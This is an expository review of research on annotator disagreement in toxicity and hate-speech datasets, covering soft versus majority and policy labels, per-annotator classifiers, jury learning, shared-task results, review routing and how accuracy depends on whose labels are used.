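*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) divides the causes of disagreement about toxicity into differences between annotators, problems in the text, unclear instructions and randomness. Identifying which cause applies to a particular post is much harder. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues had a linguist assign a main cause to each of 2,574 tweets that five crowd workers had disagreed about when judging offensiveness. The linguist attributed 66% to subjectivity, 20% to ambiguity, 14% to missing information and under 1% to careless work.

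The figure for careless work is low partly because the dataset's builders had screened out poor annotators. The other shares are less certain because the linguist had to infer the causes of disagreement from the tweets. About 40% of the tweets seemed to have several causes, and a second linguist agreed with the first only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59.

The disputed tweets in *Consistency is Key* came from the same dataset, and annotators contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted one another. People with firm, opposing beliefs shouldn't do that, so the linguist's 66% probably overstates how much disagreement comes from lasting differences in belief, at least for the most disputed tweets. Two experts in that study also tried to sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other, and their final categories didn't predict how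 consistently people labelled the items.

Guidelines can also settle some disagreements that Sandri and colleagues call subjective. One of their examples is the tweet "2nd wave about to be a bitch", which some people find offensive because of the swearing. A rule allowing swearing that isn't aimed at anyone would settle the label, however annotators feel about the word.

Annotators sometimes give different answers without really disagreeing. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), expert annotators reviewed their answers for 47 English Reddit comments that they all thought had a toxic implication, though they had often described that implication differently. At first, all their answers matched for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the experts corrected errors and accepted different answers that were all correct, the figure was at least 72% for every question.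 They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to reasonable differences in interpretation, though they may have been lenient in judging their own work.

Missing instructions are probably the largest removable source of disagreement on yes-or-no questions about short posts. One set of detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, even on tweets chosen because people had disagreed about them. Much of that disagreement presumably also came from differing beliefs, because people without a shared rule have to rely on their own views. A shared rule can lead them to choose the same label even if their beliefs still differ.

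Researchers don't yet know how much of the remaining disagreement comes from error, ambiguous text or differing readings of the rules. They could learn more by having people label the same posts twice, a few weeks apart, using detailed guidelines. If people contradicted themselves about as often as they contradicted one another, lasting differences in belief or interpretation would explain very little of the remaining disagreement.

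## What each kind of label teaches a classifier

Some posts will end up with split labels, however detailed the guidelines are. Dataset builders can settle each split with a single gold label, or they can train the classifier on the split itself. A classifier would learn quite different things about the neighbour post from these two approaches.

### Training on a gold label or a soft label

A classifier turns a post into a probability *p* that the post is hateful. Training compares *p* with a target *t* and computes a loss, which grows as the two move apart. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times across the training data. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss:

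loss = −[*t* × ln *p* + (1 − *t*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

With a gold label, *t* is 1 for "hateful" or 0 for "not hateful". With a soft label, *t* is the share of annotators who said "hateful", which is 0.6 for the neighbour post.

| Classifier's *p* | Loss, majority label (*t* = 1) | Loss, soft label (*t* = 0.6) | Loss, policy label (*t* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
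| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 4.61 |

Under the majority label, the loss keeps falling as *p* approaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty about a post that four in ten people found harmless. Under the soft label, the loss is lowest when *p* is 0.6. Under the policy label, which applies the exemption for condemned quotations, training pushes *p* towards 0.

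Builders don't need a special training method to use soft labels. They can treat the ten answers as ten separate training examples, six with a target of 1 and four with a target of 0, and the average loss is the same as for the soft label.

Majority voting causes another problem when a classifier learns from many similar posts. Suppose 60% of a large crowd would label any post that quotes hate speech to condemn it as "hateful", and three random members of the crowd label each post. The majority label will be "hateful" for about 65% of the posts. Which posts get that label depends on who happened to label them, so the classifier can't learn the difference from the text. Its best prediction is 0.65 for every post, and with a threshold of 0.5 it will flag them all. Soft labels from the same people would average 0.6. Policy labels would all be "not hateful", provided the annotators applied the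 policy's exemption for condemnation, and the loss could fall almost to zero if the classifier learned to recognise condemnation.

Builders can also keep gold labels and make more limited use of the disagreement. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) mentions methods that leave out posts with unclear judgements or give posts different weights in training.

### One output per annotator

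A soft label of 0.6 doesn't show which annotators found the post hateful, or whether the same annotators object to other posts like it. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built classifiers that predict each annotator's answer separately, then combine the predictions by vote.

In the most successful design, a shared language model (BERT) turns the post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label from those numbers. The loss for a post adds up the errors for the annotators who labelled it, so each output layer learns only from its own annotator's labels, while the shared model learns from everyone's. For a new post, every output layer predicts a label, and the majority prediction becomes the final label.

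The researchers tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 posts labelled by 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels and scored both against the majority labels.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| One output per annotator, shared language model | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
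| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |

The new model raised F1 by only about two points. It wrongly flagged fewer posts, but recall fell by almost nine points, meaning it missed more hateful ones. Raising the ordinary classifier's threshold would also have traded recall for precision, so it might have achieved part of the same gain. Completely separate models did worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one.

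The design with one output per annotator beat the ordinary classifier at predicting labels for two of six emotions, or four of six after the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer. The scores varied so much between training runs that most of these differences mean little. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) addresses the shortage of labels by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group. It reports better results than majority labels or one model per annotator, with less computation.

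The method can't distinguish between the reasons annotators differ. If they reported their own views, the outputs learn those views. If they were applying a policy, the outputs also learn each annotator's habitual mistakes, and the final vote removes only the mistakes that most outputs don't share. Every annotator who saw the Gab post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labeled it hateful, but only 44% of the outputs did, so the model classified it as not hateful.

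### Predicting a jury's verdict

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts how individual annotators would label content. A moderator fills the 12 seats on a jury by specifying traits such as gender, race or politics. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022), the moderator of a parents' forum reserves eight of the seats for parents.

The system uses methods from film recommendation software to predict how toxic each annotator would find a new comment, based on the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to. It then draws 100 juries that fit the moderator's specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also change the jury to suit the topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women, and find the smallest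 change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

The researchers trained the jury system on the ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, which run from 0 to 4. A standard classifier missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the annotators' identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the gain came from knowing the individual, which fits the findings by Orlikowski and colleagues. The improvement was largest for the groups whose ratings the standard classifier had predicted worst. The average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

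Eighteen moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, then designed juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries that the researchers could analyse, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the dataset. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% for other comments.

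Some of the verdicts in that 14% may have changed because the predictions improved, rather than because the jury was different. The juries' verdicts and the original decisions came from different models, and the jury model predicted the average rating of ordinary groups of ten annotators more accurately (an error of 0.27 against 0.41). Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the dataset's own mix of annotators would have separated the two effects. The experiment also had no policy to check verdicts against, so it can't show whether the changed verdicts were better.

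A jury built from one dataset may also behave differently on another. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language and found that the effects of annotators' traits and attitudes varied considerably between them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and to escape blame for its decisions.

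### Competitions on learning with disagreements

The Learning with Disagreements competitions let research teams compare such methods on the same data. The 2023 competition used four datasets on offensive language, abuse, misogyny and hate speech. One contains 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people. Whenever everyone in one group disagreed with everyone in the other, it was the immigrants who had labelled the tweet as hate speech.

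Leonardelli and colleagues explain that when annotators split three to three, leaving no majority, the organisers assigned the single gold label at random. This included the tweets that most clearly divided the targets of hate speech from the other annotators. The soft label for these tweets was 0.5, which at least records the split.

The competition's 2025 edition moved on to irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None of its datasets is about hate speech, so it can test the methods but not how well they moderate content. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks: predicting the soft label for an item and predicting each annotator's answer. Fifteen teams took part.

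The three best systems for soft labels all predicted each annotator's label first and then combined the predictions. The overall winner on both tasks fine-tuned a large language model and put as many of an annotator's earlier labels into the prompt as possible. These labels greatly improved the predictions, while demographic details added almost nothing. But another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model.

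Predicting individual annotators' labels was still hard. The irony dataset is the closest to content moderation, with posts and replies from Twitter and Reddit and a pool of 506 annotators. The winning team got 28.9% of its individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a program that always gave the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that program. Teams did better on the dataset's soft labels, probably because errors about individuals partly cancel out when the labels are combined.

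Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether a system could predict the views of a new annotator, let alone those of a platform's millions of users.

### Datasets between the two approaches

Methods that learn from disagreement assume that the disagreement is informative. That's doubtful for datasets whose instructions neither asked for annotators' opinions nor gave them a full set of rules. Röttger et al. ranked 11 English datasets and rated only five as very aligned with either the prescriptive or the descriptive approach. The other six, by Cercas Curry et al., Talat and Hovy, Davidson et al., Zampieri et al., Founta et al. and Caselli et al., fall in between.

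| Place in the ranking | Datasets | What annotators worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Very descriptive | Sap (two datasets); Kumar | Prompts that clearly invite personal judgement |
| Moderately descriptive | Cercas Curry | Guidelines that leave plenty of room for expert opinion |
| Neither | Talat and Hovy | Eleven criteria, some open to opinion, such as using a "problematic" hashtag |
| Neither | Davidson | A brief definition that includes the writer's perceived intent |
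| Moderately prescriptive | Zampieri | Some formal criteria in very brief guidelines |
| Moderately prescriptive | Founta | Detailed definitions, without comprehensive published guidelines |
| Moderately prescriptive | Caselli | A short decision tree, with discussion of disagreements |
| Very prescriptive | Vidgen (two datasets) | Very detailed guidelines, with experts helping to settle disagreements |

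Röttger and colleagues call the middle of this range "undesirable" because the datasets there neither survey opinion properly nor apply one belief consistently. A majority vote doesn't fix this. Suppose the instructions say only to flag "hateful" posts. One annotator flags slurs and quoted insults, another flags slurs and ethnic jokes, and a third flags quoted insults and ethnic jokes. Each kind of post gets two votes out of three, so the majority label is "hateful" for all three kinds, even though each annotator would have allowed one of them. A classifier trained on these labels learns a rule that nobody wrote down and no annotator holds, and replacing one annotator could change it.

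Such datasets can still work well for obvious cases. Röttger and colleagues note that annotators can agree very closely, even with minimal guidelines, when a dataset contains only clear hate and clearly harmless posts. Problems arise with posts like the neighbour's, whose label depends on a decision the instructions left to each annotator.

In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) found that most of the datasets they examined were meant to train yes-or-no classifiers, which need consistent labels. But many of the definitions unintentionally left room for annotators' opinions. For example, Davidson and colleagues didn't specify which groups could be targets of hate speech, so annotators had to decide whether insults to a group such as a profession counted.

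Even a clear definition doesn't guarantee that a classifier will learn it. *DefVerify* (2024) identified the definitions behind six widely used hate speech datasets, trained models on the datasets and tested them with an expanded version of HateCheck. For most of the datasets, the model failed to recognise some kinds of hate that the definition explicitly mentioned. The annotators may have overlooked these parts of the definition, or the dataset may have had too few examples of them.

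### Testing under another definition

Talat and Hovy's dataset covers only racism and sexism. A classifier that learned its labels perfectly would not flag a homophobic post, which would count as an error on a test set that also covers homophobia. The low score would result from the difference in coverage rather than from poor learning.

Testing a classifier on a second dataset usually can't isolate the effect of the definition, because the posts change too. Relabelling the same posts is more informative. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues did this with alternative definitions in *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023), and agreement between annotators remained inconsistent. They also found that classifiers didn't always do best on data from the source they were trained on. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) relabelled three datasets of toxic text, allowing several labels per text, and this didn't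 necessarily raise agreement between annotators either.

*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) shows how much a classifier's score depends on the test labels. The researchers trained classifiers on each of four datasets, tested them on the other three and tried relabelling the data. Of the 12 pairs of training and test sets, 7 got their best F1 when both sets were relabelled. Scores rose whenever the relabelled test set was Waseem's or Founta's, but fell when it was Davidson's or HateXplain.

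The researchers suggest that the original labels in the first two datasets contained a lot of noise, which relabelling corrected. Relabelling may instead have brought the training and test sets closer to a shared idea of hate, which would raise scores even if the old labels had been reasonable under their own definition. Neither explanation accounts for the lower scores on the other two datasets. A builder who sees F1 rise after relabelling should therefore check a sample of posts against the written definition before concluding that the labels have improved.

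The best-controlled comparisons use the same items and vary only the question. Balagopalan and colleagues did this with factual and normative labels, and training on the wrong kind for the task reduced accuracy. Kern and colleagues varied only the layout, and classifiers did no better on labels collected with the layout they were trained on. A classifier can learn the difference between two questions only if that difference is large or systematic enough. Nobody seems to have run the comparison most relevant to content moderation, in which people label the same posts under two detailed policies and a classifier trained on each set of labels is tested on both sets.

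### Datasets meant for both uses

Builders could avoid committing to one definition by labelling its parts separately. Khurana and colleagues list five questions that a definition of hate speech should address:

- Which groups can be targets?
- Does it matter whether the target group is dominant in society?
- Does it matter who is speaking?
- What kind of negative reference to the group counts?
- What effects could the post have?

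The third question covers what speakers are doing with their words, such as reclaiming an insult. The fourth separates abuse of a person from abuse of a person *as* a member of a group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but it counts as hate speech under this scheme only if something, such as a slur, ties it to the target's group.

The list is meant for writing definitions, but dataset builders could also turn it into separate questions for annotators. For the neighbour post, annotators would record that it contains an insulting generalisation, that the target is defined by national origin, and that the writer rejects the insult. A program could then label the post "not hateful" under a policy that exempts posts whose writer rejects the insult, and "hateful" under one that doesn't, without anyone relabelling it.

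This works only for distinctions the builders recorded, such as the writer's attitude to the insult. The computed verdicts are also factual labels, so they may be harsher than people's direct verdicts. A careful builder would collect direct verdicts for a sample of posts under each policy and compare them with the computed ones.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, by Sachdeva and colleagues, is an existing dataset with separate ratings for several attributes, including violence. Lai and colleagues used 39,461 of its posts, which have almost six annotators each. The annotators were unanimous about violence on 36% of these posts. The corpus also has an overall severity score for each post, calculated with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together.

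A platform that bans only calls for violence can use the separate violence ratings. A researcher who wants to rank posts from mild to extreme can use the overall severity score. A platform can't derive a policy from that score alone, because a quoted insult and an ethnic joke could be equally severe, and a policy might allow only one of them.

Builders can also ask every annotator to apply the policy. They then adjudicate the disputed posts and publish the original answers with the final labels. A platform can train its classifier on the final labels, while researchers can use the original answers to find unclear rules or model individual annotators. This costs little extra because prescriptive projects usually already collect several labels per post.

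But those original answers record how people read a policy, which may differ from how they feel about the post, so they aren't descriptive labels. To get both kinds of label, builders have to ask people how the policy applies and what they personally think, with guidelines detailed enough to help them distinguish the two questions. Participants in the study by Ross and colleagues had only Twitter's short rule to go on, and they nearly always gave the same answer to whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it. Asking for the personal view first, before the policy can influence it, would probably help too.

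Khurana and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the definition fixes some aspects and deliberately leaves others open. For example, builders could specify which kinds of insult count but let annotators decide which groups need protection. Builders would then treat disagreement about the groups as a finding, but would have reason to revise the guidelines if annotators disagreed about the insults.

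### Choosing posts for human review

Platforms often let a classifier handle the easy posts and send the uncertain ones to people. A model with one output per annotator can measure its uncertainty by how evenly its predicted votes split. If it predicted six votes to four for the neighbour post, the variance of those votes would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab corpus, Davani and colleagues found that this variance tracked human disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's probability. The average variance was 0.049 when the model was right about the majority label and 0.170 when it was wrong, although some errors had near-unanimous votes.

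Other models can be confident about the posts that divide people. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model that gives quick probabilities instead of written answers. Across 142,658 news-site comments, the model's uncertainty had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how evenly human raters had split over whether each comment was toxic. Using that uncertainty to pick out the most disputed quarter of the comments gave a ROC AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 30% of the raters had called it toxic.

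Overall, the model's confidence was unrelated to human disagreement (correlation −0.04), although individual comments fit Yadav's warning that a model can be least uncertain about the posts that most need a person's judgement. Not every model has this problem. On a smaller shared sample, the ROC AUC was 0.56 for the cheap model and 0.75 for Perspective API. Lai and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of four small open language models generally rose with annotators' disagreement, but the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose a label that no annotator had chosen.

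Yadav raised the ROC AUC from 0.46 to 0.75 by asking the cheap model narrower questions. The model judged six features separately, such as whether a comment was obscene, threatening or insulting, and Yadav measured the uncertainty of its answers across them. The improvement disappeared on posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where the score was 0.52, perhaps because those six features don't match what people disagree about in hate speech.

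Even a perfect measure of disagreement may pick the wrong posts for review. Yadav supposes that leaving up a toxic comment costs 5 units, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a human review costs 0.5. He treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. The expected costs are then:

| Raters who call the comment toxic | Leave it up | Remove it | Send it for review |
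|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 5 in 10 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 in 10 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Review saves most when one rater in six objects to a comment. When raters are evenly split, it saves nothing, because removing the comment costs no more than paying someone to review it. In Yadav's simulations with these costs, using the six narrower questions to choose comments for review was about as good as choosing at random, while using the model's ordinary confidence worked better. He attributes this largely to coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity so much that when it gave a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, only about 24% of raters agreed, close to the one in six at which review saves most. A platform with well-calibrated probabilities should calculate the expected costs directly.

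Using the calculation in the last row of the table, the platform would remove the neighbour post automatically, although the policy exempts it. The calculation is wrong because it uses the share of people who dislike a post as the probability that the post should be removed. A platform with a written policy needs the probability that the post breaks the policy, which it can estimate only from policy labels. It might still want to send divisive posts to its policy team as evidence about whether a rule needs changing, but it should queue them separately from likely mistakes. Because some models make confident errors, the platform should also have people check a random sample of its classifier's high-confidence decisions.

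## What accuracy measures under each kind of label

People who check a sample of a classifier's decisions compare them with labels, so the score depends on whose labels they use. A classifier that leaves the neighbour post up is right under the policy but wrong under the majority label. If each annotator judges the decision separately, four of the ten agree with it.

### Three scores for one classifier

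Suppose a classifier follows the policy on 95% of posts, the policy matches the majority's view on 85%, and the average person agrees with the majority on 80%. Suppose also that these mismatches are independent.

With only two labels, two mismatches cancel out. The classifier therefore gives the majority's label either when it follows a policy that matches the majority or when it departs from a policy that doesn't:

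0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815, or about 82%

The chance that it agrees with one randomly chosen person follows in the same way:

0.815 × 0.80 + 0.185 × 0.20 ≈ 0.69

For comparison, the last column of the table shows a second classifier, which always predicts the majority label.

| Standard | Question the score answers | Policy-following classifier | Majority-predicting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
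| Policy labels | How often does it apply the policy correctly? | 95% | 85% |
| Majority labels | How often does it decide as most people would? | 82% | 100% |
| Individual labels | How often would a randomly chosen person agree with it? | 69% | 80% |

A platform that wants to enforce its policy should use the first classifier. If its engineers test on majority labels, they will choose the second, which misapplies the policy three times as often.

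In practice, a classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of disagreements between the policy and the majority, because it probably makes most of them on borderline posts, where the two are also more likely to differ. The classifier would match the majority on 90% of posts if all its mistakes fell where the policy and the majority differ, and on 80% if none did.

### Separating opinions from slips

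Individual labels include slips and changes of mind. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people who labelled the same texts twice changed about a quarter of their answers. A classifier tested on these labels scores lower when it disagrees with answers that the annotators might not repeat.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes correcting for this by testing classifiers against primary labels. An annotator's primary label for a post is the one she would give most often if she labelled it repeatedly without remembering her earlier answers. The flip rate, *f*, is the probability that one of her labels differs from her primary label.

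Researchers can't observe *f* directly, but many datasets include some posts that the same person labelled twice. When there are two possible labels, a person contradicts herself if exactly one of her two answers is flipped. The rate of self-disagreement, *r*, is therefore:

*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives:

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) ÷ 2

The researchers applied this to a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, of 1.8 million comments, each rated for toxicity by four to ten people. Few comments had enough repeat labels for a separate estimate, so the researchers grouped comments by the share of annotators who had called them toxic. In the group that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of about 0.176.

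The next step is to work out how people would split if everyone gave their primary label. Suppose a share *p*\* of annotators have "toxic" as their primary label. The share who actually answer "toxic", *p*, is made up of those people when they don't flip and the others when they do:

*p* = *p*\*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*\*)*f*

Rearranging gives:

*p*\* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (1 − 2*f*)

If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, *p*\* = (0.6 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65. The six-to-four split becomes about 65 to 35, because slips had made the annotators look more evenly divided than they were. The paper gives 0.54 and 0.28 for this example, which are the same two shares multiplied by 1 − *f*, or 0.824. The remaining 18% represents flipped labels, which the method discards.

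Finally, the researchers draw ten labels for each comment from the adjusted split and compare the classifier's decision with each label. They can then calculate precision, recall or any other measure as usual.

The correction can also remove real opinions. In the earlier example, a phrase insults one annotator in ten. If the estimated flip rate for similarly disputed comments is 8%, the formula reduces the objectors' share from 10% to about 2%. If the rate is 10% or more, the method treats the comment as unanimously harmless. Gordon and colleagues consider it unlikely that many slips would fall on the same comment by chance, but this does not address the risk of mistaking a stable minority opinion for slips.

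### The best score a classifier could get

Gordon and colleagues used primary labels to estimate how well any classifier could do. They imagined an oracle classifier that always predicts the majority label. It scores perfectly on majority labels, but on primary labels it is wrong for everyone in the minority.

| Task | Measure | Oracle's score on raw individual labels | Oracle's score on primary labels |
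|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Precision | 0.710 | 0.774 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | Recall | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photos | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

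The oracle misses half of the "toxic" labels even though it always predicts the majority label. Suppose ten people each label the same 100 comments. Ten of the comments get eight "toxic" labels each, and the other 90 get one each, for a total of 80 + 90 = 170. The oracle flags only the first ten comments, which account for 80 of these labels, so its recall is 0.47. Its precision is 0.80. The 90 labels it misses are all on comments that only one person in ten found toxic.

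The researchers also tested a real classifier built with the most popular design from a public competition on the Jigsaw data.

| Measure | Real classifier on majority labels | Real classifier on primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

Precision hardly changed, while recall fell by about 33 percentage points. The lower ROC AUC therefore mostly reflects objections to comments that the majority accepts, and doesn't mean that the classifier started removing many more harmless comments.

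The paper calls the oracle's scores the highest any classifier could achieve, and Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) repeats that the real ROC AUC is at most 0.73. The oracle's accuracy is a maximum because siding with the majority always satisfies the most people, but a classifier can exceed the oracle's recall by flagging more comments. The real classifier's recall was 0.499, slightly above the oracle's 0.494.

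A classifier's ROC AUC can also exceed the oracle's, because ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments and the oracle outputs only yes or no. Suppose nine of ten people find one comment toxic, four of ten find a second toxic, and none find a third toxic. The oracle gives the second and third comments the same score, and its ROC AUC is 0.82. A classifier that scored each comment by the share of people who find it toxic would get 0.91. The figure of 0.734 is therefore a useful benchmark for a classifier that outputs only yes or no, but one with graded scores could beat it.

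The estimates also depend on how researchers find the flip rate. For datasets without repeat labels, Gordon and colleagues borrow a method from recommendation software to predict each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. On the Jigsaw data, this method raised the oracle's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. They warn that a badly chosen setting can inflate scores and advise competition organisers to fix the settings in advance.

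The method was tested on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labelled three or more times, with each annotator's most frequent answer treated as the true primary label. The average flip rate in this sample was 0.101, close to the method's estimate of 0.112. Starting from one label per annotator, the correction closed 27% of the gap between the oracle's accuracy and its accuracy on the true primary labels, and 36% of the corresponding gap in ROC AUC.

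These results are from 2021, and much better classifiers now exist, but the oracle's scores would change only if people labelled the comments differently. Gordon and colleagues suggest dividing a classifier's score by the oracle's when comparing tasks. The real classifier's ROC AUC is 99% of the oracle's (0.726 ÷ 0.734), while its precision is only 66% of the oracle's. An engineer could do little about the disagreement, but could still try to reduce the number of comments flagged against most people's wishes.

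*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes another way to score classifiers against individual annotators, which is to find how many people's combined labels would predict another person's label equally well. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every post. One person's label matches another's 68% of the time, and the majority label of three people matches a fourth person's 74% of the time. The policy-following classifier in the first example scored 69%, so it predicts a person's label slightly better than one other person's label does. This comparison is easier to interpret than 69% alone, which sounds poor to readers who don't know how often people disagree.

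### Consent to a decision and errors under a rule

Defenders of prescriptive labels can accept these calculations and still deny that toxicity classifiers are failing. The oracle's scores measure how far people agree with its decisions. They don't measure errors under a policy, because the Jigsaw annotators rated comments for toxicity without checking them against a platform's rules. If most users dislike the exemption for quotations that the poster condemns, a classifier that applies it correctly will score badly against their labels. Gordon and colleagues themselves observe that settling many moderation decisions would take a court case, and that many people would still disagree with the ruling.

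The agreement experiment by Röttger and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the limit for both kinds of label on the same tweets. They didn't calculate these limits themselves, but the limits follow from their published figures. Suppose a share *s* of the 20 people in a group chose the more common label for every tweet. The best single label per tweet would then match a share *s* of the group's labels. If *A* is the average agreement between pairs of people:

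*s*² + (1 − *s*)² = (19*A* + 1) ÷ 20

The numbers 19 and 20 are there because nobody is paired with themselves. For people giving personal views, *A* was 0.739, so the right-hand side is 0.752 and *s* is about 0.86. For people with detailed guidelines, *A* was 0.937, so *s* is about 0.97.

One label per tweet could therefore match at most about 86% of the personal labels and 97% of the guideline labels. The real limits are probably lower, because people disagree more on some tweets than on others. If they had been unanimous on some tweets and evenly divided on the rest, the limits would be 75% and 94%.

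Some of the remaining 3% to 6% of guideline labels come from people who misread the rules. Adjudication could correct these labels, and a classifier could in principle match every adjudicated label. Personal labels can't be corrected this way, because there is no rule to check them against.

Supporters of descriptive labels can reasonably reply that although detailed guidelines raised the limit by about 11 points, they were given to different people, and nobody in the first group changed their mind about a tweet. If a platform replaces personal labels with guideline labels, its measured accuracy will rise even if its classifier makes the same decisions and its users are just as unhappy with them. In the Stanford HAI article, Gordon says that more precise definitions may not solve the problem, because annotators suppress their real views to give the "right" answer.

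Prescriptive guidelines are meant to make annotators set aside their personal views. The resulting labels can still be used for enforcement, but accuracy against them should not be presented as a measure of users' satisfaction. Röttger and colleagues agree that descriptive labels are the right tool for estimating how acceptable users would find a decision.

A platform that measures both kinds of accuracy can tell which problems better engineering would solve. In the first example, the classifier followed the policy on 95% of posts and satisfied the average person on 69%. Removing every remaining error under the policy would raise the 69% only to 71%. If the platform instead rewrote its policy to match the majority on every post, and the classifier followed it perfectly, the figure would be 80%, the highest possible when everyone gets the same decision on each post.

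Such a rewrite might still be a bad idea. Gordon and colleagues warn that counting every annotator equally disadvantages minorities, since the easiest way to raise the score is to please the largest group. They would prefer that the people affected help decide how much weight each group's views should have. Their method also assumes that an annotator accepts only her primary label. But people may be content with either decision on a borderline post, just as the experts who worked with Schouten and colleagues often accepted one another's different answers as equally correct. Some of the measured disagreement would then cause no dissatisfaction.

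### Testing against the split itself

If a classifier gives probabilities, researchers can compare them with the share of annotators who chose each label instead of testing it on yes-or-no answers. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two. If a classifier gives the neighbour post a probability of 0.9 and six in ten annotators found it hateful, the squared difference is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. A probability of 0.6 would give zero, the best possible score.

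Another measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the distribution of predicted answers with the distribution of human answers. It is zero when the two are identical and increases as they differ more. It also works for more than two labels.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) combines this approach with ordinary scoring. It tests multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. People had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post, including whether it was political and whether it was intolerant.

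The researchers first measured annotators' agreement on each question with Krippendorff's alpha. When alpha was at least 0.667, they took the majority answer as correct and calculated precision, recall and F1. When it was lower, they compared the model's answers with the split among annotators. They ran each model five times and used the share of runs that answered "yes" as the model's probability of "yes".

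Annotators agreed well about whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74). They agreed less about intolerance (0.48) and about two kinds of entertainment, which the researchers call hedonic (meant to amuse or provoke, 0.55) and eudaimonic (meant to encourage reflection, 0.38). These are the Brier scores for the three disputed questions, where lower is better:

| Model | Intolerance | Hedonic entertainment | Eudaimonic entertainment |
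|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The largest model in each family scored an F1 of 0.95 on the political question, but on intolerance the medium-sized model in each family came closest to the human split. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them overconfident, so they give the same answer in every run even when people are divided. But the largest Qwen model did best on both entertainment questions, so the pattern doesn't hold in general.

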